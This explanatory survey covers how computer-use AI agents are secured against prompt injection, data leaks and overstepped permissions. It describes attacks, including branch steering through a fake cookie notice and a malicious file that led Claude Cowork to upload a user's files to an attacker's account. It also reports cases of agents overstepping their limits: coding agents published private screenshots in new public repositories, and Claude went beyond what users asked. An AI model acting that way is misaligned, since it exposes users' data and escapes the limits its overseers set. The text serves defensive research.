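The design makes it impossible for injected instructions to add new actions, but it greatly reduces the number of tasks completed. Foerster and colleagues tested it on OSWorld, the set of desktop tasks that TClone's developers also used. Without the defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 of the tasks that software could score. With it, the first program succeeded on 31 of those tasks (28%), and at least one of five programs succeeded on 62 (57%).

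The 57% figure applies only if somebody can pick out the program that works. On a real computer, a failed attempt might already have submitted a claim or changed a file, so the 28% is a better guide to what a user would experience. Even 28% may be too high. To save money, the researchers limited the undefended agent to 15 steps, and it scored 38% on the whole benchmark, compared with a published 58% with 50 steps. The 109 tasks therefore probably leave out many of the longer ones.

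An attacker can also mislead the second model about what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The program had a routine branch for dismissing cookie notices, so it clicked the advertisement and opened the attacker's site. They call this "branch steering", because the attacker chooses among branches that the planner wrote. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying structure stopped some versions of the attack but not others, and another AI model could not reliably tell the fake notices from real ones.

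Piet and colleagues would avoid the problem by having the program use structured calls to websites, so that no model has to find a button. They examined WebArena, a set of tests on working copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. All of its tasks could be planned in advance if complete and trustworthy calls existed for each site, and 81% of them would need no AI model while the program ran.

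Few websites offer such a complete set of calls. Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, built them by hand for the test sites and wrote an agent, Baya, that plans with them. Baya completed 77.8% of the tasks, against 55.1% for a conventional agent that used only the browser. Planning ahead cannot account for all of this difference, because a conventional agent that could also make structured calls completed 66.7%. No injected instruction succeeded against Baya in a separate security test. Baya took about 327 seconds per task, against 60 for the browser agent.

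Planning in advance cannot handle a request such as "find the email from my boss and do whatever it says", because the email determines the steps. It also leaves values open to manipulation. A program written to copy a receipt's total from an email will copy a false total if the email contains one. Chow and colleagues exclude this kind of attack from Baya's guarantees.

### Masking the screen before each action

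An assistant can safely see any part of the screen where an attacker controls nothing. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) hide reviews, comments, advertisements and other untrusted parts of a web page behind labelled boxes. An isolated AI model reads what is behind a box and can answer only with a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. These answers cannot contain an instruction like "open this website". On ten websites built for the study, agents completed about as many tasks as they did without the boxes, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost.

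*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) also restricts what the agent may do with the answers. It divides each action into choosing what to do and finding the right place on the screen, because an attacker can interfere with either. Suppose a user asks an agent to copy a customer review into a product's "Description" field. Text in the review might lead the agent to choose the "Title" field instead, or a misleading advertisement could make it click in the wrong place even if it chose the right field.

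The second problem affected the design by Foerster and colleagues. In four of five attempts, content planted on a forum page made the system downvote one post when the user had asked it to upvote another. The program ran as the planner had written it, but the model that located the button gave it the wrong coordinates.

For the receipt, Secure-CUA would enter the total in these steps:

1. The software covers the text of the email with a labelled box but leaves the form's own labels and buttons visible.
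2. An AI model looks at the masked screen and writes a short program for the next action, which asks for the receipt's total as a number and types it into "Amount".
3. An isolated model reads the email and returns 42.50.
4. Another model finds the "Amount" field on the masked screen, without seeing the email or the figure.
5. The software checks that the field accepts typing and enters 42.50.

Choudhary and colleagues express the requirement as an equation. In simplified form:

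action = f(trusted part of the screen, g(untrusted part of the screen))

g is the information to extract, and f is the way that information may affect the action. The model must set both before anything reads the untrusted part. For the receipt, g is the total and f is typing it into "Amount". Nothing in the email can change the field or turn the typing into a click on "Submit", although a false total would still go into the form. Similarly, the program passes along the merchant's name as a sealed value, so the model that chooses the actions never reads it.

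After each action, the software masks the new screen and the model writes another short program. The model can therefore respond to an unexpected login page, which the blind planner would have had to foresee.

This flexibility seems to preserve most of the agent's usefulness. Choudhary and colleagues ran 400 WebArena tasks with three AI models, five times each. Secure-CUA completed 53.55% on average, against 55.12% for an undefended agent and 13.17% for the design by Foerster and colleagues. The effect varied widely by model and website. Claude Opus 5's completion rate fell by 13.4 percentage points on one website, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose by 20.4 on another, perhaps because masking removed clutter. Tasks took about three times as long with the defence.

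None of those 6,000 runs included an attack. The argument that Secure-CUA is secure rests on a mathematical proof, which assumes that the software has correctly labelled everything an attacker might control. The researchers wrote the labelling rules by hand for each website. If a rule missed one place where a merchant's text appears, such as a suggestion under the "Merchant" field, the proof would no longer apply. The tests also covered only websites, whose code helps to identify who supplied each part of a page. The code of a desktop mail program may be less useful for this.

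### Fixed policies that depend on intent

CSAgent, described in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025), checks what the assistant is about to do, regardless of what it has read. Developers prepare the policies for their application before release, using an AI model to draft them. The policies list the application's functions, the reasons a user might have for using each one, and the conditions that apply in each case.

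The conditions for deleting a file, for example, depend on the reason for deleting it. If the user asked to clear out temporary files, the file must be in a temporary folder and old enough. If the user asked to delete a particular file, the request must name that file, and the system must not depend on it. The check allows a function call only if every condition in the policy for that function and intent holds at that moment.

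An AI model identifies the intent of the user's request and any details, such as a recipient or a spending limit. It works from the request and the computer's settings, so a web page or an email cannot change which policy applies. A service in the operating system then checks each action before it runs. Some functions, such as reading the time, are always allowed, while others, such as resetting the system, always need the user's approval.

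The same method covers structured calls, typed commands and clicks. For a click, CSAgent uses the coordinates to find the element in the system's list of what is on the screen, then looks up which function that element triggers. A click at (648, 108) becomes "submit claim", which a policy can allow or refuse. The policy-writing tool has to analyse the application's source code for this lookup to work. The researchers used open-source Android applications, but an outsider would need the developer's help to do the same for a commercial expenses program.

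CSAgent covers a wider range of failures than the other two designs, because a policy can catch the assistant's own mistakes as well as injected instructions. Gong and colleagues tested it in three settings. On AgentDojo, where agents use structured calls, injected attacks succeeded 47.18% of the time without protection and 1.97% with it. With protection, the rate was 0.11% for typed commands and 1.21% for Android applications.

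The paper's headline figure of 0.64% is the geometric mean of those three rates; the ordinary average is about 1.1%. For the commands and the Android applications, the researchers paired users' requests with actions that did not fit them and counted how many the policies allowed, rather than attacking a working agent. The result for clicks therefore shows that the policies can recognise an unsuitable action, but it is weaker evidence of how well they would stop an attacker who knew the rules.

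CSAgent reduced task completion by 9.33% on average. The loss was under 5% for commands and Android applications. Most of the overall loss came from AgentDojo, where many tasks depend on email or web pages, because CSAgent treated both as untrusted and blocked actions that relied on them. In AgentDojo's workplace messaging tasks, agents under attack completed 65% of users' requests without CSAgent and 18% with it. The tests ended a task at the first refusal, whereas a real user could approve the action and let the assistant continue. But CSAgent would still interrupt tasks such as copying a receipt from an email.

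### Who writes the policy

The main objection is that a user's request is too vague to serve as a policy. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that an ordinary application has a fixed purpose, so its developer can declare the permissions it needs and other people can inspect its code to check. An assistant in effect writes a new program for every task, so reviewers have no fixed program to inspect and must rely on the user's request.

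In one example, a user tells an agent to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done". GitLab is a service where programmers share code and discuss problems. The agent should be able to open issue 745 and write in its comment box, but should have no other access to GitLab or the browser session. The user then asks for a summary of the issue, which requires different permissions. By then the agent has read the issue, part of which a stranger may have written, so it is no longer safe to use the agent's memory to set the new permissions. Erasing the memory would be secure, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

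"Copy this receipt into my expenses" is even vaguer, because it doesn't specify whether to attach the receipt, which category to choose or whether to submit the claim. Under a strict policy, the assistant would leave the form unsubmitted, but under a loose one it might submit a claim that the user wanted to check.

One reply is that software can now work out the policy from the request. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) notes that separate permissions for every task have been an ideal in computer security since 1975. Companies settled for permissions based on job roles because nobody could reissue an employee's access for each piece of work. An agent receives its task as text, so a program can calculate the permissions at that moment.

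That is a good argument for calculating permissions, but it does not make the request any clearer. Gong and colleagues had AI models write policies for the same functions several times. Even with randomness at its minimum, the policies had an average similarity of 0.76, where 1 means identical, and 0.60 when compared by meaning. The same request could therefore get a different result each time a policy is written.

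Google's Chrome browser already uses a form of this approach. According to Nikolić and colleagues, a separate model that web pages cannot reach vets each of the agent's actions, and the browser limits the agent to data from sites relevant to the task. However, Zhou and Zhang (2026) observe in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that checking whether an action contributes to the task does not establish that the user authorised it. For example, searching the whole mailbox might help to find a receipt, but the user may have meant the assistant to read only one email.

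Zhou and Zhang also distinguish information that can inform a decision from information that can authorise one. For example, the assistant could look up the accounts department's address in a company directory to complete a message the user had requested. But an email that tells the assistant to send the email's contents to a new address does not authorise it to do so.

Administrators can write the policies instead, which makes them consistent and lets someone review them in advance, but the policies then have to cover tasks that the administrators have not seen. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents under a strict policy based on standards from NIST, the US standards institute. The policy blocked at least one action in 675 of 2,051 trials, about a third. Network restrictions were the most common cause, and agents that ran into one had an average of 10.5 refusals in the trial, mostly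 because they kept trying. Some of the blocks were intended, since the policy deliberately made some tasks impossible.

Users know best what they meant, but they seem reluctant to decide in advance what an agent may do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a software background. Some of them wrote rules that set spending money, sending information, deleting things or reading private data to "allow", "ask" or "never". Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which put the decision off until the agent acted. The rules blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the agents' unrequested actions than requiring approval for every action did.

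Christodorescu and colleagues address the problem with clicks differently, with a system called ceLLMate that checks the messages a browser sends to a website. However the assistant clicks, submitting an expenses claim sends a message to the expenses site, and ceLLMate can check the amount in that message against a policy. The website's developers have to explain what its messages mean. Foerster and colleagues add that desktop programs have no equivalent point where software could intercept every action. A policy on the browser's messages would also have to match the policy on any connector or typed command that can file the same claim. Zhu and Wang (2026) study this problem in detail in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*.

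### A policy for the receipt

Suppose the user writes: "Copy the £42.50 receipt from the open email into my expenses form." A small policy for that request might look like this:

| Action | When the policy allows it | Basis for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read an email | It was open when the user made the request | The request |
| Type an amount of money | The site is the employer's expenses site and the figure is £42.50 | The request and the employer's settings |
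| Type the merchant and date | They go into the matching fields of the same form | The request |
| Attach a file | It came from the same email | The employer's rule that claims need a receipt |
| Submit the claim | The user approves the completed form | A standing rule |
| Anything else | Never | The default |

This policy would block an instruction to forward the login code, because no rule allows the assistant to read messages or send email. It would also block a claim for £425, but only because the user mentioned the amount. If the user had written only "the receipt", the figure would come solely from the email, which an attacker might control.

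The same rule would block an honest claim if the form asked for the price before tax and the tax in separate fields. At the UK's standard VAT rate of 20%, a £42.50 receipt comes to £35.42 plus £7.08 in tax. The assistant would correctly type £35.42 in the first field, and the rule would stop it because the figure is not £42.50.

The developer of the expenses program could prevent this with a rule that the two figures must add up to the total. The user is unlikely to think of this rule, and an AI model that drafts the policy from the request alone has not seen the form. A simpler rule that no figure may exceed £42.50 would accept both entries and still block £425, but it would allow a mistaken claim for £4.25.

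## Whether application and sandbox boundaries contain an assistant's effects

Access scopes and sandboxes limit what an assistant can reach, but users mostly care about what it learns and what happens as a result. In most of the failures reported in 2026, the boundary worked as designed, but information or effects still got past it, usually by a route someone had allowed.

### Private information in an allowed window

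Suppose the user has approved only the mail program and the expenses form. While the assistant is reading the merchant's email, a notification with a new login code from the bank appears over the corner of the mail window. *MINIM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same example, in which an agent helping to answer an email receives a verification code that appears on screen, although it doesn't need the code.

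Other people's information also appears in windows the assistant is allowed to see. A mail program usually lists senders and subject lines next to the open message, and none of those senders agreed to let an assistant read them. Anthropic strongly advises against using Claude's screen control in applications that contain other people's personal information. Taken literally, that advice rules out almost every mail program and shared calendar.

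The harm grows if the assistant passes on what it has seen. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested this without an attacker. They filled a mock workspace of six applications, including a messenger, a calendar and a shop, and gave 15 AI models ordinary requests. In one, the user asks the agent to send a colleague the office supplies list, but the open shopping list also contains personal items. For each of 117 such scenarios, they had listed what the agent's message had to include and leave out. Twelve of the 15 models disclosed something they should have left out in more than half of the scenarios, and the average was 67.9%.

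These figures overstate the risk in ordinary use, because the researchers had searched for scenarios in which other models leaked information. The differences between models are more informative. Claude Opus 4.7 included everything required in 81.2% of scenarios and leaked information in 13.7%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything required in 96.6% and leaked information in 98.3%. Both had access to the same applications, so the difference came from the models' discretion.

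In the main test, the models received the applications' contents as structured text. The leaks continued when agents operated the applications themselves, and further tests traced the problem to the mixture of content rather than the use of images. Replacing screenshots with the accessibility tree would therefore probably not help. *VisualLeakBench* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models also copied sensitive text from pictures into the notes they saved and the material they sent to outside services.

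One remedy is to filter the screen's contents before the model receives them. Yu and colleagues' system, MINIM, runs on the user's device and gives each element in the accessibility tree two scores, one for how sensitive it is and one for how necessary it is to the task. It then applies a fixed rule:

- If the element is unnecessary, remove it.
- If it is necessary and sensitive, replace the sensitive part with a placeholder.
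- If it is necessary and not sensitive, keep it.

The rule would remove the bank's code from the receipt task. If the expenses site then asked for its own login code, that code would be necessary but still sensitive, so the assistant would receive only a placeholder. The user, or other software on the device, would have to type the real code.

Yu and colleagues report that their filter substantially reduced unnecessary disclosure on web pages where they planted codes and notifications. They did not test it against prompt injection. *CAPED* (2026) applies the same idea to phone screenshots, and asks the user only when the agent needs an area that the filter has covered. Both systems can hide part of an allowed window, which an access scope cannot, but they depend on software correctly judging what the task needs.

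### How far a screenshot can travel

When the AI model runs on the vendor's servers, each screenshot leaves the computer soon after the assistant takes it. OpenAI says a user's ChatGPT data settings govern how it handles the screenshots Codex takes. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that outside tools may log what they receive and that information from one task may carry over into another. How long the data stays exposed depends on how long each company keeps it.

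*PixelLeak*, published by the security company Glow on 29 September 2026, describes a much more public route. Glow found more than 13,000 internal images from developers at over 300 organisations on GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code. The images were in more than 900 repositories, or project stores, that anyone could open.

The developers had asked coding agents to change how a program looked and to show reviewers before-and-after pictures. People can attach pictures to a review through GitHub's website, but the agents worked from the command line, which had no equivalent. Some agents put the pictures in a public repository instead.

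Glow reproduced the behaviour with Claude Code and a private copy of Minesweeper. According to the agent's recorded reasoning, the project was private and reviewers could not see images stored in it. To satisfy the request, the agent created a new public repository for two screenshots.

At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, the published images included a utility company's billing records. The manufacturer's security team missed them because the agent had used the developer's personal account. In 93% of the cases Glow found, the images were in a repository under an employee's own username. At a software vendor, over a dozen agents saved the method as a reusable instruction within a week. They went on to upload more than a thousand screenshots and recordings of the company's product.

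Glow has a commercial interest in the problem and does not name the organisations. Its account of why the agents did this relies largely on the laboratory test. Developers at about a third of the organisations also used a small tool made for publishing screenshots, so in some cases a person may have chosen the method, though the images were public either way.

An access scope that included GitHub would not have prevented this, nor would a sandbox that allowed connections to it. The agents needed GitHub for their work, and the site offers both private and public storage. *AI Agents Exposed 13,000 Private Developer Screenshots From Hundreds of Companies* (Kavichselvan, 2026) reports that Glow recommends controls on particular actions, so that an agent is blocked or must wait for approval when it tries to create a public repository, make a private one public, or send files to a personal account.

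### Clicks that affect other applications

An action in an approved application can affect one that the user never approved. In Anthropic's example, Claude clicks a link in an email and it opens in Chrome. Hiding the Chrome window also prevents Claude from seeing what its click did. Some links take effect as soon as they open, such as those that confirm a booking or cancel a subscription. If the user is signed in to the site, the request may also be made under their account.

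An access scope therefore covers more than the names on its list:

effective reach = the approved applications + whatever they can open, run or sign in to

Letting an assistant use an application also gives it access to whatever that application can reach. This adds almost nothing for a calculator, but a browser can reach every website where the user is signed in, so approving one browser can amount to approving a mailbox, a bank and an expenses program.

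The second term is also large for terminals, the file manager and the settings application. Anthropic warns users about these applications, but the warning does not limit what they can reach. A terminal can start programs that read files belonging to applications the user has refused to approve. Opening a document in the file manager usually starts another program, and the Mac's settings application can change the permissions that the scope depends on.

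These wider effects can also be missing from the record a user checks afterwards. Codex's review pane lists changes to a project's files, but a change Codex makes through a desktop application may not appear there until the application has saved it to disk and the project is tracking the file. A changed preference in another program might never appear.

An assistant's effects can also reach other AI agents. After the exercise in which a researcher's prompt led Claude to send out cloud credentials, Anthropic staff shared the prompt on the company's Slack, a workplace messaging service, to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of the company's own agents read Slack. The staff then added distinctive text to the discussion so that they would notice if an agent picked it up. Posting a message is an ordinary use of a messaging application, but this one could have given instructions to agents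 the sender had not considered.

### How data left a working sandbox

A virtual machine would keep the link off the user's desktop, but data can still leave through the network destinations it permits. Anthropic learned this with Claude Cowork, which needs access to Anthropic's own service.

In one attack, a malicious file in the user's workspace folder led Claude to upload other files from that folder to the attacker's Anthropic account. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was ..." Anthropic writes. The network control allowed the upload because its destination was approved.

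Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations. It now describes each entry as a grant of capability, because approving a destination allows every function available there. Approving Anthropic's own service had also allowed uploads to any customer's account. Similarly, a network rule that lets the assistant submit a claim on an expenses site may also let it change the bank account that receives the reimbursement, if the site offers that setting.

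Anthropic's fix checks which account a request belongs to. A program inside the virtual machine now forwards requests to Anthropic only if they carry the session token issued to that machine. The check has to happen there because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of other customers.

Claude Code had a different problem. When someone opened a project folder, it read the project's settings before asking whether they trusted the folder, and those settings could make commands run. A developer who opened a stranger's project to review it could have run the stranger's code without agreeing to anything. Anthropic received three reports of this type of vulnerability between mid-2025 and January 2026. Claude Code now waits for the user's consent before it processes the settings, and Anthropic advises other developers to treat a project's files with the same suspicion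 as a request from the internet.

Outside researchers disclosed the weaknesses in both products to Anthropic.

Anthropic also found that the hypervisor and the established isolation software, gVisor and seccomp (a Linux feature that restricts a program's requests to the kernel), were dependable. The network control that failed was one Anthropic had built itself. Established tools have survived years of attacks by well-funded opponents, so developers have good reason to use them where they can.

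The comparison is not entirely fair, however. A hypervisor has to keep one machine's memory and files separate from another's, which is difficult but well defined, whereas Anthropic's control had to distinguish legitimate uses of a service from illegitimate ones. A standard network filter that checked only the destination would also have allowed the same upload.

A sandbox can also fail to confine an effect to one session. If an injected instruction ends up in the assistant's memory or in a mounted folder, the assistant may load it again at the start of the next session. Discarding the virtual machine does not remove it, because the folder is on the user's own disk. Anthropic expects the problem to grow as agents keep more information between sessions.

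### One check for every route to the same effect

In October 2026, Zhu and Wang proposed attaching the check to the effect instead of the application. An agent might share a document through a window, a typed command, a script or a connector. If the check covers only the window, the agent can share the document by another route. Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *From Denial to Detour* that a refusal should apply to the effect and not only to the call that the software refused.

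In Zhu and Wang's design, whoever sets up the system first lists the effects that matter and every route to each one. They start where an effect becomes permanent, such as the expenses service's database, and work backwards. After that, each action passes through these steps:

1. Software translates the click, command or call into a standard description that includes the operation, the recipient and the quantity.
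2. It checks the description against the user's permissions and the effects so far, then issues a ticket that works once and only for that route.
3. Just before the effect becomes permanent, it checks everything again, including whether the target has changed since the first check.
4. The receiving system returns a receipt. If no receipt arrives, the outcome counts as unknown, not as a failure.

In the receipt example, clicking "Submit" and sending a create_expense command would produce the same description, a claim for £42.50 to the employer, and would get the same answer. The assistant still could not use a ticket for the click to send the command, because the command might fill in missing fields differently. The last step prevents double claims by requiring the software to check whether the claim went through before anything tries again, if the connection drops after the assistant submits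 it.

Zhu and Wang prove that an agent cannot get a forbidden effect past the check by switching between listed routes. The proof depends on nine assumptions, the first of which is that the list matches the real system. If the developer of the expenses program adds a new way to submit claims and nobody lists it, the proof does not cover that route.

Their test system had 12 effects, each with five routes, making 60 in all. They generated 1,732 scenarios and ran each through two versions of the software, producing 3,464 records, and every outcome matched the expected one. They also worked out how weaker designs would handle the same scenarios:

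| Design | Scenarios handled correctly | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| A guard on the graphical interface only | 576 (33.3%) | Forbidden actions by any other route, among others |
| One policy shared by all interfaces | 1,440 (83.1%) | 96 route switches, 96 late changes to the target or its state, 100 forbidden combinations |
| The full design | 1,732 (100%) | None |

A shared policy checked each step separately, so it missed combinations in which an assistant read a confidential document, which was allowed, and then sent its contents to an outsider.

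The percentages depend on the mixture of scenarios that Zhu and Wang chose, so they do not estimate how many real attacks each design would stop. The test did not include an AI assistant, and the software handled prepared descriptions of actions instead of operating real applications. The perfect score shows that the program follows its own rules. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because the researchers have kept the code and records private.

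The design also leaves out much of what a screen-reading assistant uses. Zhu and Wang exclude free-form typed commands and say screenshots, the clipboard and shared files would need further rules. Their software recognises a click only if someone has registered the form and button, so commercial desktop programs are as hard to cover as they are for CSAgent.

Some violations would escape even a complete list of routes. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, describe an assistant that arranges a meeting and may reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. Suppose it offers Tuesday when a busy slot on the calendar is a routine meeting, and Thursday when the same slot is a confidential interview. Each offer is harmless alone, since the user is free at both times. But the choice of day depends on the secret, so it can reveal something about it. The rule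 the assistant has broken compares two runs:

same request + same permitted information → same disclosure

Any single run satisfies this rule, because it matches itself. A monitor that sees one run at a time therefore cannot catch a violation unless it also flags runs that did nothing wrong. Pandey and colleagues prove that this holds whatever AI model or method the monitor uses. Nine AI models approved nearly all the actions when they judged them one at a time, but flagged the violation when they saw both runs together.

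Other combinations occur within one run, where software can catch them. In a separate test, a working agent exceeded the user's overall consent in 22 of 60 runs, even though each step was permitted. A guard that considered the steps together prevented all of these violations.

### Telling a bug from a limit of the boundary

A simple test is whether the harm would still have happened if every part had worked as its designers specified. If not, the failure is a bug that can be fixed without moving the boundary. Otherwise, someone has to change the boundary or accept the risk.

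| Failure | Would it happen with every part working as specified? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Project settings ran before the user consented | No | Ask first, as Claude Code now does |
| A login code appears over an allowed window | Yes | Silence notifications or filter the screen |
| An email link opens an unapproved browser | Yes | Check links before opening them, or isolate both programs |
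| Files left through an approved destination | Yes | Limit the account and functions as well as the destination |
| Agents published internal screenshots | Yes | Require approval for making anything public |

The failure in which files left through an approved destination is the hardest to classify. Anthropic writes that the sandbox worked, but also that its network control failed. The control checked destinations, as its designers had specified, so the fault was in the specification. Anthropic could correct it quickly because it runs both the virtual machine and the service. It could not have made the same correction for another company's website without knowing how that site identifies its accounts.

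Developers can look for such limits before an incident by testing for the effect they want to prevent. For the receipt task, they could set up a test account with a fake login code visible in an allowed window. They would run the task many times with each of two codes, keeping everything else the same, and record whatever leaves the computer, including the claim, any messages and the web addresses the assistant opens.

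An AI model's output varies from run to run, so one difference proves little. But if the output changes consistently with the code, the code is influencing something outsiders can see. The developers can then trace the steps that led there. If a step broke a written rule, that points to a bug in whatever should have enforced it. If every step was permitted, the rules allow the leak. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because it covers only the situations the developers thought to try.

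## Whether people notice what they are approving

If an assistant's task is to submit an expenses claim, no access scope or sandbox can stop it from submitting one with the wrong amount. Asking the user to approve the claim first helps only if the user notices the error.

### What a 93% approval rate means

The largest body of evidence comes from Claude Code, which originally asked for permission before running commands or changing files. According to Anthropic, users approved roughly 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later figure of 97%. Anthropic attributes the high rate to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them.

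The approval rate cannot establish this alone, because most requests probably deserve approval. It combines two quantities:

approval rate = (harmless share × harmless requests approved) + (harmful share × harmful requests approved)

Suppose one request in 100 is harmful. A careful user who refuses every harmful request, and also 6% of the harmless ones because they would prefer another approach, approves about 93% of all requests. A user who refuses 7% of requests at random has the same approval rate but lets through 93% of the harmful ones. To tell these users apart, researchers need to know what share of harmful requests each refuses.

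Other usage data fit Anthropic's explanation better. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of its permission requests, so they will say no when a question engages them. Many have also turned off some or all permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for typed commands.

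New users let Claude Code work with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI. Experienced users do so roughly twice as often, but they also interrupt Claude more. Anthropic concludes that experienced users tend to step in when the work goes wrong instead of checking each step. That approach works only if they notice the problem in time.

### How many harmful requests people refuse

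To measure the refusal rate directly, Anthropic ran a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did nothing. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6% of the time.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is good evidence of fatigue. Fatigue was only part of the problem, though, because even testers who had seen few prompts missed about five dangerous commands in six.

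The testers worked in a test environment and might have been more careful with their own files. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing these prompts with automatic review. Still, developers would have to be much more careful than the testers were to raise 13.6% to a reliable rate.

People did much better in the simulated day that Yan designed for participants from outside the software industry. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action refused those seven 59.6% of the time and approved the actions the task required 94.1% of the time, so they were reading the requests and distinguishing between them.

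Several differences could explain the higher rate. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved, while Anthropic's testers had to interpret a command. More than a third of Yan's prompts were also for unrequested actions, so participants were often reminded to be careful. Some of these actions posed little danger. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers might welcome. More worryingly, 12 let it read private messages.

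### Supervising an agent's work

Approval prompts at least signal when the user should pay attention, whereas someone supervising an agent as it works, or checking the result afterwards, has to decide when to look more closely.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three 12-person studies using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. In the first, employees of a large technology company used it for tasks such as ordering a pizza and comparing aquarium ticket prices. Of the 31 attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical errors, 16 ended with a wrong result. One participant read in the agent's log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed this, although the browser showed only two.

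For the last study, the researchers built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the original display were. The study had only 12 participants, which could be too few to detect a modest gain in accuracy. Still, the increase in misplaced confidence is a reason to test any new approval screen before relying on it.

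*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) also found that people were often confident in code whose defects they had missed. Thirty-six participants did programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects the automatic checks did not catch. They found and fixed 28 of 71 of these defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five.

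Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Programming skill also seemed to help. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no apparent difference.

A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a single warning at the start of a session would soon wear off.

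Supervision does have benefits. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 16 manipulative web designs, such as boxes already ticked in the company's favour. People either used the websites themselves or watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator doing so, with the option to stop it. Those supervising Operator avoided the manipulation more often on ten designs, equally often on four and less often on two. For harmful default settings, avoidance rose from 33.3% to 80%.

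Much of the improvement came from caution. Participants often ended a task when Operator did something unexpected, so they could avoid a trick without recognising it. But they also tended to look only where Operator was working. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." A user watching an assistant fill in an expenses form might likewise check only the field the assistant is typing in and miss a ticked box elsewhere on the page.

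### Fewer and better-placed prompts

Asking for permission less often would probably reduce fatigue and keep users more alert. Anthropic cut permission prompts by 84% with Claude Code's sandbox, which would reduce a session of 50 prompts to eight. But in Anthropic's experiment, even people early in a session refused only about 17% of dangerous commands.

Yan's study is a better test of where prompts should appear. For one group of 44 participants, an AI model approved eight routine actions and passed ten to the user, including all seven that went beyond the task. This placement was close to ideal, because users should have refused seven of the ten prompts. Yet they approved 46.1% of the actions that went beyond the task, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw all 18 prompts. Removing the routine prompts reduced people's effort but did not make them noticeably more careful.

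The participants who wrote their own rules saw about 11 prompts each and approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that reached them. Selection may explain part of this gap, since people who set a category to "never" did not see prompts for it. But writing the rules did not make participants stricter when they had to decide.

None of Yan's participants saw more than 18 prompts, so the study cannot show how much reducing the number would help over a long working day. It does suggest that the number of prompts matters less than whether people understand the consequences and have a reason to refuse. In the study by Tang and colleagues, participants almost always examined an action, such as placing an order, when Operator asked them to confirm it. A request to submit a £425 claim may get similar attention because it names a sum of money. That is also a reason not to ask for approval to scroll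 or open a page first.

### Automatic review in Claude Code

Anthropic has responded by having software, rather than the user, review most requests. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate AI model decides whether each risky action may run. Anthropic began making this mode the default for users on its individual and team plans in August 2026. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that from version 2.1.283, terminal sessions start in auto mode on every plan.

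Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the steps:

1. Actions that only read or search run without review, as do edits inside the project folder.
2. For everything else, a fast filter decides whether to allow the action or flag it, leaning towards flagging.
3. If the filter flags the action, the model considers it again, this time reasoning about the likely effects and what the user authorised.
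4. If the model still objects, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to decide.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations or the material Claude has read. Claude therefore cannot influence the review with a plausible justification, and an instruction hidden in a web page does not reach the reviewing model directly. A separate filter scans what Claude reads and warns Claude about suspicious instructions.

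Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real actions in which Claude, trying to help, had gone further than the user wanted. Auto mode missed about 17% of them, though with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

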